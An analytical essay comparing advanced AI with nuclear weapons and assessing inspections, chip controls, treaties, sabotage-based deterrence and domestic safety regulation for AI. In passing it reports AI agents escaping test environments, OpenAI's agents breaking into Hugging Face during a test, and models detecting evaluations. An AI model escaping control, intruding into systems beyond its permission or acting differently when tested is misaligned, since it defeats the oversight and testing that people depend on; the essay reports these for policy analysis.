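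The same governments came to disagree more about remedies. Many American officials see restrictions on chip sales as a protection against dangerous uses of AI, while the Chinese framework lists those restrictions as a risk. China wants the UN to lead and has helped found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but Trump's officials oppose new international structures. The EU has a binding law, Britain still relies mostly on a testing institute, and the United States has a voluntary accord.

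Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, reads Chen Yixin's essay as a sign that China will not give up political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. If he is right, countries are most likely to agree on matters that threaten neither, such as telling each other about escaped AI agents. A stricter agreement would need a shared measure of when a model is too dangerous. Ministers at the Seoul summit planned to work on one, but neither summit since has adopted one.

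## Is the danger comparable to nuclear weapons?

Researchers at the University of Cambridge have collected 55 analogies for AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over all the others. It can be a claim about how dangerous AI is, a proposal for how to control it, or both. The claim about danger is most convincing for the worst case, since AI that escaped control or helped to start a pandemic might kill as many people as a nuclear war. But AI has so far done nothing comparable to the destruction of two cities by nuclear weapons.

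### Who makes the comparison

Elon Musk makes the boldest claim, that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). The phrase could mean that AI is more likely to cause a disaster, that the disaster would be worse, or both.

Dario Amodei recommends the history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself with the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 Szilard wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. In July 1945 he petitioned the US government not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. The comparison fits, since Amodei is also helping to build something he fears because he thinks others would handle it worse.

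Amodei has also likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that people could turn into weapons, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of a *Foreign Affairs* article from September 2026. His claim is narrower than Musk's, because uranium harms a city only if somebody makes a bomb from it.

CIA director John Ratcliffe told a conference in Washington on June 30, 2026, that the capabilities of frontier models were "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Eighteen days earlier the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* describes the speech as a tacit defence of that policy. According to Semana's *Director de la CIA lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la inteligencia artificial*, Ratcliffe meant that AI could shift the balance of power between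 countries as the bomb did, not that it works like a bomb. He also supported faster adoption of new technologies despite their risks, which suggests he was not warning of a catastrophe.

Other officials use the comparison to urge the United States to build advanced AI quickly, because they see the main danger as another country building it first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge, where the original project enriched uranium. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that his department later posted that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that "THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

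### Jensen Huang's objection

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has repeatedly rejected the comparison. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel reminded him that Amodei had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang called such comparisons "lunacy". When Patel compared chips with enriched uranium, Huang called that "a lousy analogy".

In a talk at Stanford, Jensen Huang explained why he rejects the comparison between Nvidia's graphics chips and nuclear weapons. He said that a billion people have the chips and that he recommends them to his own children, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*).

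This is a good argument against treating a chip as a bomb, but it is weak against Patel's comparison with uranium. Uranium has peaceful uses too, and a technology that is harmless in nearly all its uses can still be catastrophic in a few.

Patel asked why a chip should not count as a weapon if it can run a model that finds unknown flaws in all American software. Huang replied that countries should talk to prevent such uses, and that the United States should stay ahead. When Patel asked about a Chinese company reaching this capability first, Huang said, "It's not good." So he accepts that AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands, but he doesn't think withholding chips is the answer.

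Huang also said that Americans would come to hate AI if people scared them into thinking it was "somehow a nuclear bomb". He may be right, but that wouldn't show that the comparison is wrong. He has a financial interest in rejecting the comparison, since export controls based on it cost Nvidia sales in China.

### The two dangers side by side

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| How harm happens | Blast, fire and radiation, then damage to the climate and food supplies | People misuse it, or AI systems act against their developers' intentions |
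| How fast it spreads | Within an hour for the strikes, over years for the famine | From hours for a cyberattack to decades for a gradual loss of control |
| Who can cause it | The governments of nine countries | Developers, and perhaps anyone with access to a capable model |
| Whether it acts by itself | No | Yes, to a growing extent |
| Benefits | Mostly from separate civilian technology, such as power stations | Large, and from the same systems that pose the danger |
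| Evidence | Two destroyed cities and many test explosions | Laboratory tests and limited incidents, with the worst outcomes inferred |

A nuclear explosion kills people directly, whereas an AI model can do harm only through something else, such as a terrorist who follows its instructions or a power network that it disables. Each extra step gives people a chance to stop the harm, but it also makes the danger much harder to estimate, because people have to guess how each step would go.

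Most harm from AI would therefore build up more slowly than the harm from a nuclear strike. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, suggests nuclear winter as a closer parallel than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would cool the climate, and the damage would spread through farming and trade in ways nobody can predict exactly. The essay's AI examples are disinformation that sows distrust and algorithms that increase polarisation. These may spread in a similarly unpredictable way, but they are far milder than a global famine, so the parallel fits the spread of the harm better than its severity.

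Many more people could misuse AI than could start a nuclear war. Companies around the world built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, and governments built two. Few organisations can afford the chips to train the most capable models, but Klyman and Piliero point out that anyone can download many models one generation older. Users can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply by training it further on dangerous data. The danger this creates depends on how much a model can help someone who lacks materials and practical skill.

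The biggest difference is that AI can act by itself, as it did when agents escaped from test environments in 2026. People can launch a nuclear warhead by mistake, but a warhead has no goals and can't try to escape human control. That kind of loss of control matters most in the debate about AI.

AI's benefits are also harder to separate from its dangers. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so governments can allow nuclear power but forbid that level of enrichment. Klyman and Piliero find no such dividing line in AI, because a system that helps chemists make new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. These benefits give people a good reason to accept more risk than they would for a weapon, although they don't make the worst case less bad. They also give companies a reason to distribute AI as widely as possible.

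### How well each danger is demonstrated

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people and showed that nuclear weapons can destroy a city. One difference Klyman and Piliero listed between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths". Two years later, the *Foreign Affairs* article noted that the escapes of AI agents had still caused no large-scale damage.

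The worst nuclear outcomes are also inferred. Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, so nobody has seen two nuclear powers destroy each other's cities, and estimates of the famine that might follow come from climate models. But the nuclear inference takes fewer steps, and it has a much firmer starting point in explosions that scientists have measured. Arguments about extinction from AI start from systems that nobody has built yet, and they depend on what goals those systems would have and whether people could stop them.

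Jagannathan (2026) argues in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes* that AI is the greater worry, partly because no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and even rogue states seem to hold back unless they face annihilation.

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are compatible with a yearly risk that most people would find alarming. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through all 81 years without one would have been 0.99 multiplied by itself 81 times, or about 44%. The *Foreign Affairs* article also attributes part of the record to luck, and cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a time when the world came close to disaster.

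### The case for likeness

In March 2026, Bhaskar Chakravorti, who teaches at Tufts University, argued in *Foreign Policy* that people should consider AI alongside nuclear weapons instead of automatically comparing it with electrification or the Industrial Revolution (Chakravorti, 2026). He sees similar risks to whole systems from both technologies and a similar need for coordination. He also compares their early years, which he describes as a time of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions.

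Most of these similarities are in how people behave around a new technology. The United States and China are racing each other, and investors have put huge sums into AI companies while governments are still drafting basic rules. This behavior doesn't show that AI could do as much damage as a nuclear war. Investors also speculated wildly on railways in the nineteenth century, and railways never threatened human survival. Brinkmanship and weak institutions make an accident more likely if a technology is already dangerous, so Chakravorti's argument better supports a claim about how likely a disaster is than about how bad it would be.

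Andreas Kluth's Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the rivalry over AI to the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth thinks this image is too optimistic for AI, because two rivals need repeated encounters to learn to leave each other alone, and AI is changing too quickly for that.

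He prefers an image from Thomas Schelling, a Nobel laureate who studied nuclear strategy, in which two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, since both would burn, but either can provoke the other or make a mistake. The image fits the AI race well in one respect, because companies and countries that fear an accident may still take more risks to avoid falling behind. But a match lights only when someone strikes it, and AI agents have already attacked other systems without being instructed to.

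Klyman and Piliero accept that AI and nuclear weapons both pose catastrophic risks, have led to arms races and could cause disaster through miscalculation. But they judge the differences more important, mainly because so many companies and countries develop AI and software is so easy to copy. These differences make AI harder to contain but don't make its worst outcome less severe.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons goes too far when it includes mutual assured destruction, in which each side knows that if it attacked, the other could still destroy it. The nuclear powers have shown each other that they have the weapons for this, but no country has shown that it could destroy another with AI.

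### Who holds the decision, and who holds the weapon

Writing in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons accepts the comparison in one respect, which is how much power one person can hold. The American president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Similarly, the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may harm millions of people, though only later and through malicious users. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and Gibbons wants institutions to limit the power of AI executives too.

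She thinks executives currently face weaker checks than the president does. Voters choose him, Congress can impeach him, the vice president and cabinet can remove him from power under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of war. Executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors.

Gibbons is right that executives lack the president's legitimacy, but her argument is less convincing on safety. Nuclear weapons could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, so impeachment would come too late, and an officer's refusal is the only one of these checks likely to work in time. People usually have longer to react to the release of a model. The government can sometimes reverse a release, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

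Her second comparison is about what the US Defense Department calls "surety", which means that nuclear weapons are "safe, secure, and under positive control". Nobody should be able to steal one, or launch one by accident or without permission. Soldiers guard the weapons, and technical systems block unauthorised use.

AI companies do almost the opposite, because they make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Gibbons acknowledges some modest precautions, such as Anthropic first sharing Mythos 5 only with trusted partners so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. But she argues that if advanced models are an existential threat, developers should guard them as strictly as governments guard nuclear weapons. She doubts this is possible while the models keep spreading and improving, and thinks surety is much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for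 AI.

Poor surety makes harm more likely but doesn't determine how severe it would be. Companies can let the public use today's models partly because a stolen model can't cause the damage a stolen warhead can. If later models could, AI's weaker surety would make it more dangerous than nuclear weapons in practice.

### The Manhattan Project as a frame

Although comparing AI with a nuclear weapon suggests caution, comparing its development with the Manhattan Project suggests that a country should build it as fast as possible. Gibbons objects to the second comparison, and recalls that Einstein came to regret signing Szilard's letter more than anything else in his life.

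The Americans raced to build the bomb because they mistakenly feared that Germany would get it first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort, because his armaments chief and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The American effort continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and three months later the United States used the bomb on Japan.

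This history shows that a government can misjudge how hard its rival is trying, and that a crash programme may continue after the fear that justified it has gone. It doesn't show that the United States has no competitor in AI now. Chinese companies build very capable models and publish many of them.

An AI race would also be harder to finish. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. AI's strategic value, by contrast, is a matter of degree. The Manhattan Project could end with a working bomb, but a country racing for advanced AI would always have a reason to want a better model, and might never feel able to stop and check for safety.

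AI and nuclear weapons also differ in who organised their development. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that private companies own most of the ideas in AI and supply most of the money. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* emphasises that in the 1940s the US government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science. The danger differs too, because the physicists could explain why a bomb would explode, while AI developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did and so are less able to predict what a new one will do.

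The historian Adam Tooze objects on different grounds, arguing in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people choose historical parallels with comforting endings. Everyone who compares AI with the nuclear arms race knows that the superpowers managed that race and that humanity survived. A comparison meant to alarm people may therefore leave them thinking that things will work out again.

### Severity and probability

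Much of the argument over Musk's claim comes from confusing how bad a disaster would be with how likely it is. Suppose three dangers each have a single possible outcome this century:

| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |
| B | 5% | 8 billion | 400 million |
| C | 5% | 100 million | 5 million |

B is as severe as A but 50 times as likely, and it would kill 80 times as many people as C, which is as likely as B. Whether A is more dangerous than C depends on what the speaker cares about, since C is 50 times as likely, but A has the higher expected death toll and would leave nobody to recover.

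In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, but less likely to cause extinction. By those forecasts, AI is "more dangerous" only if the term refers to the risk of extinction.

No existing AI system has shown that it can kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon, so the comparison fails as a statement about the present. Musk's broader claim that AI poses the higher risk is unproven. It depends on the probability of events that have never happened, and informed people disagree enormously about that probability.

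If companies build AI that people can't control, or that lets small groups make pathogens that could cause a pandemic, the harm could be as great as that of a nuclear war. It could even be greater, because many people would probably survive a nuclear war and could try to rebuild, while an AI system with lasting power might prevent survivors from rebuilding. This possibility is enough to support the May 2023 statement's call to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as nuclear war.

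## Would nuclear-style controls work for AI?

Since 1945, governments have tried to control nuclear technology with inspections, limits on materials, treaties and deterrence, and many proposals for controlling AI borrow from these methods. Two equally dangerous technologies may need very different controls if one requires rare metal and the other is software, so whether these methods would work for AI doesn't depend on whether it is as dangerous as a nuclear bomb.

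### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She included studies that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and examined a nuclear case or theory, leaving out works that discuss the comparison without going far into nuclear history. The 43 studies are therefore mostly by people who expected to learn something from that history, so they can't be used to estimate how many experts think nuclear-style controls would work.

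The studies address four problems:

1. how to handle a powerful technology in its early years
2. how rival states can manage the danger to their security
3. what international institutions and agreements should do
4. how a country should regulate safety at home

Hatz found that nuclear history can supply useful concepts, warnings and bolder options even where AI differs from nuclear technology. One group of researchers combined theories of arms races and patent races, and found that investing in safety can increase the danger, because a competitor that feels safer may release a less mature system sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a warning from the Soviet spies who got through the Manhattan Project's security. He rejects plans to leave most safety work until just before someone builds very powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and leave little time for it. The bolder options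 date from 1944 to 1951, when scientists and officials seriously proposed that nations hand their atomic technology to an international body.

Hatz is right that a comparison can teach something without being exact. But she also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI, so by her standard the comparison would count as useful almost whatever it showed. A government choosing a policy needs to know whether a particular control would work.

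### Inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert it to weapons. Under a basic agreement, a country declares its nuclear materials and sites, and inspectors check the declaration, largely by accounting. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 30, it should have 120 left. If inspectors find 112, eight kilograms are missing, which is the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb.

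This method can't find material at a site a country never declared. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, describes in the magazine Asterisk how the agency discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme. The agency then wrote stricter rules that give inspectors more access, but these apply only in the 140 or so states that have accepted them.

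Inspectors also need permission to enter a country. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the United Nations that his inspectors had not yet returned to Iran and were not supervising North Korea's growing programme, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *IAEA dự báo điện hạt nhân toàn cầu có thể tăng*. A month earlier, after nearly two decades of open questions about Syria's programme, he had disclosed that the country's former government had built a reactor capable of making bomb material.

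The best-known proposal for an AI version came in May 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for an international regulator in *Governance of superintelligence*. They wanted "something like an IAEA" for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, which could require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make it law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later cited the IAEA as an example when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer.

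Altman still preferred this model in October 2026. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, he described it to OpenAI's staff alongside a "Demis plan", in which the main laboratories would merge their research in one international consortium, like the European physics laboratory CERN. He also told them that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. If every company reasons this way, voluntary steps won't achieve much, which is an argument for an authority that binds them all. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that several companies had privately discussed a joint safety body, which would be a first step.

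Many of the studies in Hatz's review discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of them stress its limits. Software spreads and changes faster than nuclear material, private companies do most AI development, and the IAEA itself has struggled to enforce its rules. Robichaud sees a more basic problem, which is that people don't yet agree on which AI activities are unsafe, whereas nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like and which activities could lead to a bomb. Separating military from peaceful uses, the IAEA's central task, wouldn't help much, because a civilian model with the wrong goals could also be dangerous.

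Testing a model is also less reliable than weighing plutonium. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour during an inspection doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Inspectors could more easily check what the developer does, such as how much computing power it uses, how well it secures its models and whether it ran the tests it promised. These checks would expose careless developers but might miss a dangerous model built by a careful developer.

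### Chips and uranium

A country that wants a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which it can produce only in special plants, so controlling the material makes it much easier to control the weapon. The closest equivalent in AI is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government can count and track chips, but not ideas or data.

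Large training projects are also hard to hide. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^21 in three months. A developer would need about 32,000 such chips, in a building with a very large supply of electricity, to reach the California SB 53 threshold of 10^26 operations in the same period. Inspectors could look for such buildings much as they look for enrichment plants.

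But the comparison with uranium has limits. In a 2024 study of compute included in Hatz's review, Sastry and colleagues note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, according to reports cited in AI Frontiers. The same chips also have harmless uses, so finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner is doing with it.

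The number of chips a developer needs can also fall, while the amount of plutonium a bomb needs changes far less. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, the developer in the example would need only about 4,000 chips after three years. A fixed threshold would miss that project. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more data centres with ordinary uses.

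The hardest problem is that anyone with access to a trained model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, can copy them. The plant's yearly accounts showed that eight kilograms of plutonium was missing. A similar record for weights would list one copy at the start of the year and one at the end, even if a thief had made another in between. A stolen bomb design can also be copied, but the thief still has to find the plutonium, whereas weights are closer to a finished product.

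Someone who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run it, though usually far fewer than its developer used to train it. Chip controls may so limit how many copies a thief can run at once, but they can't undo the theft. They do even less once a company has let anyone download the weights, as many Chinese companies do.

For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues borrow only the logic of nuclear input controls and don't treat chips like uranium. Chip controls can delay a rival and help governments learn who is training the largest models. They are much less suited to stopping an existing model from spreading, so any plan that relies on them also needs companies to guard the weights of their most dangerous models.

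### Treaties and verification

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. It failed as the Cold War began, partly because governments didn't want to give up sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude, in a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Robichaud adds that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat.

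Some AI proposals invite the same objection. Dario Amodei wants to slow AI down while keeping China behind. OpenAI called for a global, US-led coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Such a coalition might help allies agree on standards, but China has little reason to join one led by its main rival.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) did much better. Countries agreed on its text in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Members that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them, and agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, without a deadline. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted IAEA inspections and received help with civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this bargain became possible only once the superpowers could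 destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading further.

Several researchers have proposed nuclear-style controls for AI. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind would let only countries with adequate AI regulation own powerful chips, according to the September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval published in Russian translation. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, member countries would regulate frontier models at home, share AI's benefits widely and deny essential supplies to countries that stay outside. Both plans would divide the world into countries allowed to have the technology and those that are not, which is also a common complaint about the NPT.

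Nuclear-style controls would also restrain the wrong countries first if the main danger is loss of control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, but the superpowers went on building them, and when the Cold War ended they had 57,000 aimed at each other. In AI, American and Chinese companies build the most capable models. A similar treaty for AI could limit misuse by keeping those models from other governments and criminals, but it wouldn't stop an American or Chinese company from building a system that its own staff couldn't control.

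An agreement between the leaders would need a way to detect cheating. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests differed only on how many inspections each side could make on the other's territory every year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. That August, they and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but they continued testing underground.

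Governments could limit an AI treaty in the same way, by starting with the largest data centres and leaving out small experiments and new ideas. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, also in Hatz's review, supports this approach. Baker argues that checking an AI agreement could become no harder than the work nuclear inspectors have already done successfully. This would require the agreement to focus on things inspectors can check, such as chips, and governments to develop the technical methods and institutions in advance. The argument is plausible, but the preparation is demanding because governments would have to start it before they had agreed on a treaty.

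Another essay in AI Frontiers proposes a simpler solution, that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. The auditors could then learn about methods and plans as well as chips, but each country would fear that they were spying. Jeffrey Ding found a similar obstacle in past American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the safety technology, the more sensitive information each side had to reveal, and the more trust it needed.

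### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an AI version of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the world by building superintelligence first, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, for example with a cyberattack on the model's training or, if that failed, a physical attack on the data centre. Each country would know this and so would not try.

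The proposal is attractive mainly because it requires no treaty and little trust. Large data centres are also easy targets. But nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish an attack after it has happened, whereas the AI version depends on stopping a project before it succeeds.

The threat of sabotage therefore has to be far more reliable. Suppose a government would gain 100 points from a reckless move if it got away with it, and would lose 10,000 points in a nuclear war. It should hold back if the chance of war is above about 1%, because it would then lose on average. Now suppose the worst it could suffer is the loss of some data centres, and that it would lose 40 points if that happened. It would still gain on average unless the chance of successful sabotage was above about 71%.

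Such reliability would be hard to achieve. AI improves step by step, often inside a company, so a rival would see nothing as obvious as a missile launch at the decisive moment. It might attack too early and start a war over a project that was never going to succeed, or wait until the developer had already copied the model to other places. Destroying a data centre also leaves the researchers and their knowledge intact.

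Kluth doubts that AI is stable enough for Cold War-style deterrence, and compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Threats of sabotage could make that game more dangerous if neither government knew how far the other would go.

Baum and colleagues' proposal, also in Hatz's review, conflicts with this one. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. But the more credible that threat is, the less willing a government will be to attack a rival's data centre, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal depends on such an attack being likely.

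Israel's air strikes on nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are probably a closer precedent than mutual assured destruction. The first strike didn't end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. Inspectors later discovered a secret weapons programme there, which special UN teams dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War. Sabotage may delay a programme, but someone still has to check what the other side does next. The attacker must also be willing to risk retaliation, and that risk is much greater between the United States and China than it was for Israel in 1981.

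### Whether AI is too general to control this way

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the whole nuclear model in a June 2025 essay in AI Frontiers. They describe the non-proliferation system as "essentially an export cartel", which supplies countries that want nuclear energy and refuses those that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They argue that nothing in AI is scarce enough for this, because China can learn to make better chips, developers can find more efficient methods, and freely available models are often good enough for business, crime and most military tasks. Export controls only give a country time, which it must then decide how to use.

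They also argue that AI has too many uses for one system of control. They prefer to work through institutions that already regulate those uses and to set standards for them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel and the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. They think pursuing an IAEA for AI takes up time that governments could spend on these more practical solutions.

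This argument is convincing against a plan to control all AI, but the best-known nuclear-style proposals are narrower. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to inspect only projects above a high threshold, which would exempt almost every business that uses AI. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might give its owner a lasting advantage. Which country got it first would then matter more than they assume it does for ordinary AI.

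Regulation by use can also miss incidents that happen during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital, bank or airline had adopted the model, so a regulator that watched only the customers would have missed it. The regulatory approaches Horowitz and Kahn prefer also aren't necessarily lenient. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, a stricter rule than any the United States applies to AI.

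Governments could combine several models. Many of the researchers in Hatz's review expect several overlapping bodies, with functions like those of the IAEA, civil aviation bodies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Inspectors could then oversee the few largest developers, while other regulators oversee AI in medicine or banking.

### How good the nuclear record is

The *Foreign Affairs* article makes a different objection, that the comparison flatters nuclear control. Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and only nine have them today. In the version published by Minval, the article attributes much of this restraint to causes other than inspections and treaties:

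- South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, in return for protection and access to markets.
- Sweden and Switzerland found a bomb too expensive.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies.
- South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them as apartheid was ending.

India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb because they were determined to have it and could withstand the pressure not to. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, joined the NPT only in 1992. Avoiding nuclear war also took luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine almost fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

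Robichaud accepts most of these facts but draws a more hopeful conclusion in Asterisk. Between 1949 and 1964, the great majority of studies called the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Yet most countries that could have built one since then have decided not to. Robichaud credits a combination of security guarantees, inspections, export controls, sanctions, occasional force and a growing norm that respectable countries don't seek the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, but after India's test in 1974, exporters listed the equipment they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and the agency hired more experts.

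The two accounts disagree more about how much credit the institutions deserve than about what happened. The evidence favours a middle view, that inspections and treaties did not stop determined governments but made a bomb slower and riskier to build and helped other governments to reassure their neighbours. This record is a good counterexample to the claim that powerful technologies inevitably spread, but a weaker reason to expect controls on AI to succeed to the same degree.

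The nuclear system relied on two superpowers that could each offer protection to countries without a bomb. Nobody has yet made a similar offer that would persuade the United States or China to limit its own AI. Countries like Sweden also saved money by giving up a bomb, while giving up advanced AI could cost a country more every year as other economies adopted it.

Governments also acted on nuclear weapons after seeing the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that the escapes of AI agents are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure, and that waiting for a disaster that would do so is too dangerous.

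### What transfers best

The controls on nuclear power stations are the easiest to copy for AI, because a country can adopt them without waiting for its rivals. Hatz finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are quite optimistic. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (October 2026), the nuclear scholar Christopher David LaRoche and the podcast host Ankit Panda argued that controlling AI at home is more urgent than building an international system.

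The main principle of nuclear regulation is that the operator must show that a plant is safe, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. Under the AI version, which researchers call "affirmative safety", a developer would have to show that certain risks stay below a limit fixed in advance. OpenAI already writes safety cases before major training runs, but it decides itself whether they are good enough. A nuclear-style regulator would make that decision and supervise the model's development and testing as well as its release.

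American nuclear regulators also use a numerical benchmark of no more than one accident that damages a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation. More than 400 reactors were running worldwide in 2025, according to Báo Quảng Ninh. If each only just met the benchmark, the world could expect about one such accident every 25 years. Engineers can estimate this risk by studying how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and which combinations of failures could damage the core.

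Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a frontier model, because its developers often can't explain why it behaves as it does. Altman has called a 10% chance of killing everybody unacceptable, but no government has set a limit on that risk, and no developer could prove that it had met one. For now, a regulator would have to rely on tests, secure containment and rules about what a model may do, and refuse permission when the evidence was too weak.

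Two other practices need less new science. Nuclear operators report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them, and researchers advise AI developers to decide in advance which events to report. California and the European Union already require reports of serious incidents. A nuclear-style rule would also require developers everywhere to report near misses, such as an AI agent that escaped during a test but did no damage.

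The other practice is nuclear liability law, which makes the plant's operator responsible for accidents, limits what it has to pay, and requires insurance or a promise of government money. Making one company clearly responsible would help victims of an AI disaster claim compensation. Copying the limit would be riskier. It helped nuclear companies get insurance, but an AI developer whose losses are capped would have less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

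### What the other controls would need

International inspection could work if governments agreed on a few dangerous abilities to check for and let inspectors into companies while models were still in training. They might begin with the ability to break into computer systems without being told to, since the American, European and Chinese governments have all shown concern about AI systems that act outside their developers' control.

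Chip controls would remain useful only if the most dangerous systems still needed huge numbers of chips and companies neither lost control of the models' weights nor published them. Either condition could change quickly. If researchers found a way to train a very dangerous model on a few hundred chips, inspectors could do little by counting chips.

A treaty between the United States and China would require both governments to fear losing control of AI more than they fear losing to each other. They have agreed to talk about AI's risks, but Trump still describes a Chinese victory as the danger. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like. Deterrence would also require each power to know which actions the others would treat as a reason to attack, and to be able to check that the others had not taken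 such actions themselves.

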